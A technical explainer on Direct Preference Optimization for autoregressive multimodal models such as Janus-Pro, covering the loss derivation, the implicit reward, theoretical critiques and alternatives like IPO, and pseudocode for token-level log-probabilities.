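# Direct Preference Optimization for autoregressive multimodal models: the loss, the implicit reward and training on text and image tokens

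## The models, tokens and preference data that DPO works with

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts a trained generative model so that people, or an automatic judge, prefer its outputs. Each training example contains a prompt, two outputs, and a label for the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Researchers have since applied it to models that answer questions about images and to models that produce images.

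DPO needs only the probability that a model assigns to a given output. An autoregressive model can compute this probability exactly for text, and also for images if they are encoded as a sequence of tokens.

### Next-token prediction, log-probability and KL divergence

An autoregressive model writes a sequence one token at a time. For text, a token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed list, the vocabulary. At each step a neural network, nowadays almost always a transformer, processes everything written so far and computes a score (a logit) $z_k$ for every entry $k$ in the vocabulary. The final layer that produces these scores goes by the name of head. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

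$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of three words and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

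In practice, people work with the logarithm of this number, the log-probability, because it turns the product into a sum. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "a red bus" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The phrase has probability 0.16, and its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.916 − 0.223 = −1.83. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values closer to zero mean likelier outputs. Long outputs require the logarithm because their probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. The product of 576 probabilities of 0.01 is $10^{-1152}$, which standard floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, but it can easily represent the sum of their logarithms, about −2,653.

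Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the sequences in a dataset but does not mark any outputs as ones to avoid. Preference training adds that negative signal, and it usually involves two copies of the model. The policy is the copy being trained, and the reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before preference training began.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference:

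$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For a question with only two possible answers, the reference model might give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy might give them 0.9 and 0.1 after some training. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Swapping the two models gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not a distance in the usual sense. Each logarithm in the sum is the log-ratio of a single output, here +0.588 for "yes" and −1.609 for "no", and KL divergence is the average log-ratio over outputs that the policy produces.

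### Images as features and images as tokens

Images enter these models in two ways, and the choice decides whether the model assigns the image a probability at all.

Vision-language understanding models, which produce text from an image and a question, usually take in the image as continuous features. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the common design in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a small connector network maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and the language model then writes text as usual. The vectors are real-valued and do not correspond to entries in a vocabulary. The model conditions on the image, as it does on the question, and computes its softmax only over text tokens.

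A model that generates images by next-token prediction needs a finite set of possible tokens. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, supplied one with the VQ-VAE, which today's visual tokenizers build on. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of vectors. For each vector, the tokenizer finds the nearest entry in a learned table, the codebook, and keeps only its index. If the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the result is the index of (1, 0), and the small difference between the two vectors is lost. A decoder network rebuilds the pixels from the codebook entries. Nearest-entry lookup has no useful gradient, so van den Oord and colleagues copied the decoder's gradient straight back to the encoder and added loss terms that pull encoder outputs and codebook entries toward each other. After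 training the tokenizer, they fitted an autoregressive model to the indices.

The result is a visual token, an integer that stands for a patch of the image. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, built the tokenizer most relevant here, for an image generator called LlamaGen. Its codebook has 16,384 entries of 8 dimensions each. The tokenizer used 97% of its codebook with 8-dimensional entries, but only 0.29% with 256-dimensional ones. It reads the grid row by row, left to right, which gives a sequence that a standard language-model architecture can learn.

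### Janus-Pro, a unified model

A unified model both answers questions about images and generates images. *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) excludes a language model that hands its output to a separate, pretrained diffusion model for drawing, because the language model itself cannot generate an image. This matters for DPO because the language model's probabilities don't cover choices that another network makes.

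The running example from here on is Janus-Pro, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) released at the Chinese company DeepSeek in sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters. It keeps the architecture of the earlier Janus, with two encoders, two heads and one shared transformer between them. Wu and colleagues had argued that a single encoder has to compromise, because answering questions about an image depends on high-level content such as which objects are present, while generating an image depends on local texture and spatial structure.

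| | Answering a question | Generating an image |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | SigLIP-Large-Patch16-384 | LlamaGen's visual tokenizer |
| Form of the image | continuous vectors | 576 integers |
| Output head | the language model's own, about 100,000 entries | a separate image head, 16,384 entries |
| Part of the sequence that training scores | the answer's text | the visual tokens |

SigLIP is an encoder trained to match images with captions. Each encoder feeds the transformer through its own adaptor, a two-layer network. The tokenizer shrinks a 384 × 384 image by a factor of 16 in each direction, giving a 24 × 24 grid of 576 tokens. Each token is an index into 16,384 entries and takes 14 bits, so the whole image takes about one kilobyte, compared with about 442 kilobytes for the raw pixels.

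To draw, Janus-Pro reads the text prompt and then predicts 576 visual tokens one after another, feeding the codebook vector of each back in as the next input. The tokenizer's decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. One complication is classifier-free guidance, which Janus uses for image sampling. At every step the model computes one logit $l_c$ with the prompt and another, $l_u$, without it, and samples from

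$$l_g = l_u + s\,(l_c - l_u)$$

with $s = 5$ by default. Where the prompt lifts a token's logit from 1 to 2, guidance lifts it to 6. Images that come out of the model in normal use are thus draws from a much sharper distribution than the plain next-token probabilities that its training loss works with.

DeepSeek trained Janus-Pro in three stages. The first stage trained only the adaptors and the image head, and the second trained the transformer along with them on a large mixture of data. The third was supervised fine-tuning on questions about images, pure text and text-to-image examples in a 5:1:4 ratio. The final checkpoint is the natural reference model for DPO.

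Researchers disagree about how much information the codebook loses. Sun and colleagues concluded that discrete tokens are no longer the bottleneck in reconstructing images. Their tokenizer, which shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 rather than 16, scored 0.59 on reconstruction FID, a statistical distance between originals and reconstructions where lower is better. The continuous encoder of Stable Diffusion scored 0.74, though it was better on pixel-level accuracy. With a factor of 8, however, Janus-Pro would need 2,304 tokens per image instead of 576. At the factor of 16 that Janus-Pro uses, Chen and colleagues themselves report missing fine detail, for instance in small faces, and attribute it to the low resolution together with the tokenizer's reconstruction losses.

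In *From Tokens to Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Susladkar and colleagues (2026) go further and treat quantization as a basic limit, because different textures can map to the same codebook entry and no decoder can then recover the difference. They also point out that the next-token loss penalizes every wrong entry equally, even one that looks almost identical to the right one. When they converted two discrete unified models (neither of them autoregressive) to continuous generation, FID on a standard set of captioned photographs improved by 33% and 43%, while accuracy in following prompts fell by 3 and 4 points. The conversion also used a strong continuous model as a teacher and about six million training pairs, so the improvement in FID cannot be attributed to removing the codebook alone.

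Some recent autoregressive models use a shared vocabulary of text and image tokens, while others predict continuous vectors (*Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model*, 2026). Discrete tokens are still in active use. *MoETok* (2026) extends the vocabulary of a 4-billion-parameter language model with visual tokens and trains it on both kinds of token with the ordinary next-token loss. UniAR, described in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026), predicts discrete tokens and uses a diffusion decoder, which receives no text, only to render the pixels. Janus-Pro's split between a language-aligned encoder for understanding and a separate one for generation is still common, according to *What Generation Knows* (2026). A model with continuous outputs has no softmax over a codebook, so DPO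 needs another way to obtain the likelihood of an image.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$; the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing".

For understanding tasks, the prompt is an image and a question. Given a photograph of two dogs on a sofa and the question "What is on the sofa?", the chosen answer might be "Two dogs are lying on the sofa" and the rejected one "Two dogs and a cat are lying on the sofa". The answers differ by three words. For generation tasks, the prompt is text, such as "a blue cup to the left of a laptop", and the outputs are two images. The tokenizer turns each image into 576 integers, and the pixels are not used after that. Two separately generated images usually differ at most positions in the sequence, including many unrelated to the cup or laptop.

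In both cases the label applies to the whole output. It does not show which tokens made the difference or how large the difference was.

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, built preference pairs for both understanding and generation for Janus-Pro, without human labelers. For understanding, they took photographs from the COCO dataset, had the model answer questions under two wordings of the prompt, and scored each answer by its overlap with human-written captions. Dropping pairs with nearly equal scores left 1,300. For generation, they used captions as prompts, with the real photograph as the chosen image and a model-generated image as the rejected one. They kept only the 288 pairs in which CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, also gave the photograph the higher score.

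These two datasets differ in source as well as size, since the answers came from Janus-Pro itself and the photographs did not. Pairs are on-policy when both outputs are samples from the model being trained. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that people use the term loosely. In reinforcement learning it means samples from the current version of the model, but in work on preference tuning it often includes samples from the checkpoint before preference training started. The standard DPO procedure of Rafailov and colleagues samples both outputs from the reference model, which is on-policy only in the looser sense. They add that practitioners would often rather reuse public datasets than collect new ones.

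### The route that DPO shortens

The older way to improve a model using preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the classic example is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts and demonstrations of good answers. Labelers then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model, or policy, toward higher scores. This stage normally includes a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to outputs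 on which the reward model is still accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. However, PPO takes a lot of compute because it requires generating text throughout training and typically involves training a value model, which estimates expected reward and is about as large as the policy.

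Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO to replace the last two of these stages, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, with a single loss on the preference pairs. The supervised fine-tuning stage remains. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) say in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this recasts alignment as a supervised learning problem.

Reinforcement learning now requires less compute too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of new outputs for each prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs no value model.

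## From preference pairs to the loss and the implicit reward

In theory, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF has an exact solution, which gives one optimal policy for each reward function. Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to turn the loss for a reward model into a loss for the policy.

### The derivation in six steps

1. Assume a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, gives each output a hidden score, the reward $r(x, y)$. The difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

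   $$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the higher-reward response is preferred, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. RLHF trains its reward model by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

2. State the goal for the policy, which is high reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets the size of the penalty:

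   $$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

3. Solve for the best policy. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over the policy's outputs. Now define

   $$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

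The partition function $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimize equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

4. Solve the same equation for the reward by taking logarithms:

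   $$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

5. Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ occurs in both rewards, and the subtraction removes it:

   $$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

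6. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and look for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable. The negative log-likelihood of the labels is the DPO loss:

   $$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

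Suppose a question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Let the reference model give each a probability of 0.5, let the true rewards be 1 and 0, and let β be 1. Then $Z$ = 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.859, and the optimal policy gives "yes" a probability of 1.359/1.859 = 0.731. With β at 0.5, the probability would be 0.881, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model. For β = 1, β times the log-ratio is 0.38 for "yes" and −0.62 for "no". Adding $\log Z$ = 0.62 to each value recovers the true rewards, but the difference between the two values is already 1 without this term.

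Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for images. With Janus-Pro's 576 tokens and 16,384 codebook entries, it would require summing over roughly $10^{2427}$ possible images. After step 5, the loss needs only four log-probabilities per pair, one for each output under each model. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of that output's tokens.

$Z(x)$ also cancels when labelers rank more than two outputs, as they did for InstructGPT. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a full ranking by treating it as a series of choices, each made among the outputs that remain. The outputs all belong to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ drops out of the probability of each choice.

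### Why both outputs need the same input

$Z(x)$ depends on everything the model conditions on, so subtraction cancels it only if the loss scores both outputs under the same input. Ordinary multimodal pairs meet this condition, whether they are two answers to one question about one photograph or two images for one caption. The outputs can also have been generated from different inputs. Rao and Rachuri's pairs of answers came from two wordings of a prompt, and $Z(x)$ still cancels as long as the loss scores both answers under a single wording.

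Some methods against hallucination, meaning text that states something the image does not show, break the condition on purpose. They keep one correct answer $y$ and change the image, training the model to find $y$ likelier with the original image $m$ than with an altered image $m'$. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, derive the term that the correct loss would then have to contain inside the sigmoid:

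$$\beta \log \frac{Z(m, x)}{Z(m', x)}$$

The existing methods leave out this term, which can be large. Let the yes/no question above be the case for image $m$. For $m'$, let the true rewards be 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and let the reference model give "yes" a probability of 0.9. The reward of "yes" is then 1 with the first image and 0 with the second, a difference of 1. But $Z(m', x)$ is only 1.172, and the two log-ratios under the optimal policies differ by just 0.54. The missing term accounts for the other 0.46, and it varies across training examples.

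Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, found the same flaw. They write a correct answer for each of two similar images and compare the two answers under one image at a time, so the preferred answer changes with the image. Deng and colleagues instead put both images into a single input and add an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Each team reports better overall results than earlier methods on five benchmarks. Both also changed how they chose or made the contrasting images and added other terms to the loss, so these results do not show how much harm the missing term causes by itself.

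The partition function also fails to cancel when outputs are scored individually rather than compared in pairs. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) concludes that training on such data has to learn the partition function explicitly.

### The implicit reward and what pairs cannot determine

With β multiplied out, the loss contains β times the log-ratio twice, once for each output. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. Written as a difference of two log-probabilities, it is

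$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit reward is a reward function for which the current policy is already optimal. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one, and the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma$ of the margin.

To check whether writing the reward this way rules out any reward functions, Rafailov and colleagues sort reward functions into equivalence classes. Two functions, $r$ and $r'$, belong to the same class if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, so that $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. Members of a class predict the same preferences, because the extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ in step 3 by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which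 cancels.

Theorem 1 of their paper states that every class contains a reward function of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class, and by step 4 it has the required form. A further proposition shows that each class has exactly one such member, the one whose partition function equals 1. In the yes/no example, the class of the true rewards (1, 0) also contains (2, 1) and (101, 100), and its one member of the DPO form is (0.38, −0.62).

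The reparameterization therefore loses nothing that could affect preferences or the optimal policy. The theorem assumes that β is positive, that the reference model gives every output nonzero probability, and that the policy can be any probability distribution.

Preference pairs cannot determine the term $f(x)$, so implicit rewards can be compared between outputs for the same prompt but not across prompts. An answer with a reward of 0.9 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer with 0.4 on another. This does not affect which policy is best, but PPO has to deal with the term in practice. Rafailov and colleagues show that $\beta \log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline in PPO, the value of a prompt before the policy has answered it. Without a baseline, the gradient can be so noisy that training becomes unstable, and PPO typically trains its value model to estimate one.

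Theorem 1 can single out one member of each class because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, but a preference pair contains only two of them. If the log-probabilities of both fall by 10, the margin and the loss stay the same, and the lost probability goes to outputs outside the pair.

### The gradient and one worked pair

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

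Training steps go against the gradient. The first term in the square brackets therefore pushes the log-probability of the chosen output up, and the second pushes that of the rejected output down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1, the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong order. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, and a pair with a margin of +2 has a weight of 0.12, so most of the training signal comes from pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make a language model degenerate. (The appendix of their paper prints the chosen and rejected outputs in reverse order inside the sigmoid. The formula in the main text is the correct one.)

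The DPO loss pushes the likelihood of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down. Both changes act on the same network parameters, so a step that lowers the rejected output's likelihood can also lower the chosen output's, a failure known as likelihood displacement.

In this example, β = 0.1, and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40.0 to the chosen response and −38.0 to the rejected one. After some training, the policy assigns them −38.5 and −41.0.

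| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −40.0 | −38.0 |
| Log-probability, policy | −38.5 | −41.0 |
| Log-ratio | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| Implicit reward (β × log-ratio) | +0.15 | −0.30 |

The margin is 0.15 − (−0.30) = 0.45. The sigmoid of 0.45 is 0.611, so the loss is −ln 0.611 = 0.493, and the gradient weight is 1 − 0.611 = 0.389. Multiplying this weight by β gives 0.039, the size of the loss's slope with respect to either log-probability. Raising the chosen output's log-probability by another 1.0 would lower the loss by 0.038, to 0.455.

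Before the first training step, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero. Since σ(0) = ½, the loss is −ln ½ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair, regardless of the outputs, their lengths or β, and every weight is 0.5. The first logged loss is therefore a check on the code. If it is not 0.693, the two models have computed different log-probabilities for the same output, for instance because dropout (randomly switching off units during training) was active in one of them.

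In the worked pair, the reference model favored the rejected output by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7, and the policy now favors the chosen one by a factor of 12. A positive margin doesn't guarantee such a reversal. Policy values of −39.5 and −38.5 would give a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, below the starting value, but the rejected output would still be 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, the sign of the margin shows whether the ratio between the two probabilities has risen relative to the reference model, and both probabilities may have fallen.

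Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a stronger charge on this fact. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the reference model does not favor the rejected output too strongly, namely if

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The left side is −2 for the worked pair, so with β = 0.1 the true rewards would have to differ by more than 0.2. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, a variant that adds an explicit constraint favoring the chosen output.

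The condition identifies when the optimal policy still prefers the rejected output, but it does not distinguish DPO from RLHF. By Yang and colleagues' own formula, the RLHF optimum has the same defect, and DPO aims at that same optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that the optima coincide even when preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, provided that a best-fitting reward exists and RLHF uses it. Yang and colleagues add that a strongly biased reference model makes the gradient small, but the gradient weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, regardless of that bias. Their result is better read as a warning that the KL penalty can preserve a bad preference of the reference model under either method.

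### Assumptions that critics attack

The first criticism concerns the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the log-odds of a preference, $\log(p/(1-p))$, equal to a difference of rewards. According to Wills and colleagues, the model can hold exactly when the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero for any three outputs. Suppose people prefer image A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Bradley–Terry then requires them to prefer A to C 94% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, no assignment of rewards fits, even though the majority preferences give a consistent order A, B, C. A cycle, in which most people prefer C to A, is a more extreme violation.

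Wills and colleagues show that a larger network reduces only part of the excess loss. The rest depends on how far the log-odds are from summing to zero. They also show that the share of comparisons in which DPO shifts probability toward the preferred output falls short of the best achievable rate by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. This bound is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 permits a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

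Switching to RLHF would not avoid the problem, because its reward model normally makes the same assumption. Other approaches change the preference model. The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues lists several for annotators who disagree, including EM-DPO, which estimates a distribution over types of preference, and MinMax-DPO, which picks the policy with the best worst-case result across groups.

A separate objection is that Theorem 1 assumes the policy can be any distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs. DPO then finds the closest reward function the network can express, and which one is closest depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data.

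Their example has three outputs with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a policy with a single parameter θ, which assigns them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. If nearly all comparisons are between the first output and the third, DPO raises θ to make the first likelier, which also makes the second output, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 2, DPO would end up at θ = 0.5, where the average reward falls to 0.88. More labels of the same kind would not prevent this, and the labels contain no errors beyond the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes.

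To remedy this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can fit rewards the network cannot represent. They report that AuxDPO agrees better than DPO with held-out human preferences. The example proves that the failure can happen, but it uses a policy with one parameter, which is an extreme case, and does not show that the failure is common in models with billions of parameters. It still gives a reason to keep the types of comparison in a dataset roughly balanced.

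The derivation also assumes that the preference pairs cover the outputs the policy might produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate what happens without this coverage, using three outputs of which only the first two appear in comparisons. The data then determine only the ratio between those two outputs' probabilities. If the best ratio is 2 to 1, the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) have the same loss, although the second policy mostly produces the output that was never compared.

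*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, can be guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the data covers the whole output space. Online RLHF needs only a weaker, local form of coverage because it samples from the policy during training and can penalize drift where it occurs. HyPO, a variant based on this analysis, keeps the DPO loss for the fixed pairs and uses fresh samples only to control the KL divergence. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly concludes that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the strongest models.

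Preference pairs cannot cover every possible image. Rao and Rachuri's 288 generation pairs contain 576 images out of about $10^{2427}$. DPO's results on images therefore depend on the network generalizing from a few images to similar ones, which the derivation does not guarantee.

The last assumption is that people sometimes disagree. If 80% of people prefer the chosen output and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 4 = 1.39, which means a difference of 13.9 between the two log-ratios. If everyone prefers it, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the best policy gives the rejected output a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this happens for every value of β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. This case is common in practice because a pair labeled by only one person is treated as if the preference were unanimous.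 They argue that RLHF is partly protected because its reward model usually fits such data imperfectly and its rewards stay finite.

They trace the problem to the logarithm in the log-odds, which grows without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, minus the same KL penalty. Its loss for a pair is a squared error:

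$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant τ corresponds to β. With τ = 0.1, the target for the difference between the log-ratios is 5. The difference for the worked pair is 4.5, so IPO would increase it only slightly, and would reduce it if it exceeded 5. DPO would keep increasing it, with a weight that starts at 0.389 and shrinks but never reaches zero. If two outputs start out equally likely and one is always preferred, the optimal IPO policy gives the preferred one a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$. This is 0.99 for τ = 0.1 and 0.62 for τ = 1, whereas the DPO optimum is 1 in both cases.

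Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible outputs and no prompt. In one of them, given a single comparison for each pair of outputs, DPO learned a policy that always chose the top output, whatever the penalty setting, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ rose. Practitioners can also limit the problem by stopping DPO early. Another remedy keeps the DPO approach but replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the resulting algorithm is provably robust to over-optimization, in which a policy improves on the training objective while its real quality declines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that doing without a separate reward model does not remove that risk, because the implicit reward is still only a proxy for what people want.

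IPO does not remove the dependence on the reference model either. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is an offset from the reference model's own preference. The reference model in the worked example favors the rejected output by 2 in log-probability. With τ = 0.1 the offset is 5, so a policy that meets the target exactly favors the chosen output by 3. With τ = 0.5 the offset is 1, so a policy with an IPO loss of zero still favors the rejected output by 1.

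## Computing the log-probability of an output token by token

For an autoregressive model, each of the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss is an exact sum over tokens. The product behind that sum is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. It does not assume that tokens are independent, because every factor conditions on everything before it. Subtracting the reference model's sum from the policy's gives the log-ratio, with one term per token:

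$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. For text, the sum has to include the token that ends the answer. Without it, the sum is the log-probability that an answer begins with these words, so the sum for "The bus is red" would also cover "The bus is red and white". A Janus-Pro image always has 576 tokens, so it needs no end token.

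### The computation in code

Scoring an existing output is much faster than generating one. All its tokens are already known, so a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to scores) gives the predictions at every position, and the transformer's attention mask keeps each position from using later tokens. A preference pair takes four forward passes, because both the preferred and the rejected output go through the model being trained and the reference model. The two passes through the reference model need no gradients.

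```
function output_logprob(model, prompt, output):
    tokens = prompt + output
    logits = model(tokens)                  # one row of scores per position
    logp   = log_softmax(logits[:-1])       # drop the last row
    target = tokens[1:]                     # shift by one position
    picked = gather(logp, target)           # log-probability of the actual token
    mask   = 0 for prompt tokens, 1 for output tokens
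    return sum(picked * mask)

ratio_w = output_logprob(policy, x, y_w) - output_logprob(reference, x, y_w)
ratio_l = output_logprob(policy, x, y_l) - output_logprob(reference, x, y_l)
loss    = -log_sigmoid(beta * (ratio_w - ratio_l))
```

The logits and labels are offset by one position because the logits at position $t$ predict the token at position $t+1$. The log-probability of the first output token is therefore computed from the logits at the last position of the prompt. For a question about a photograph, the prompt also contains the image's feature vectors, which have no log-probability, so the mask has to exclude those positions. For image generation, the logits come from the image head.

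*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual masking rules, which count every token of both outputs but exclude prompt tokens and padding (filler that brings sequences in a batch to equal length). When log-probabilities are summed, leaving a text prompt unmasked does not change the loss, because its tokens add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel in the subtraction. The logged implicit rewards would still be wrong, and so would the loss if each sum were divided by its length. Unmasked padding is worse because the shorter output has more of it, so its terms do not cancel.

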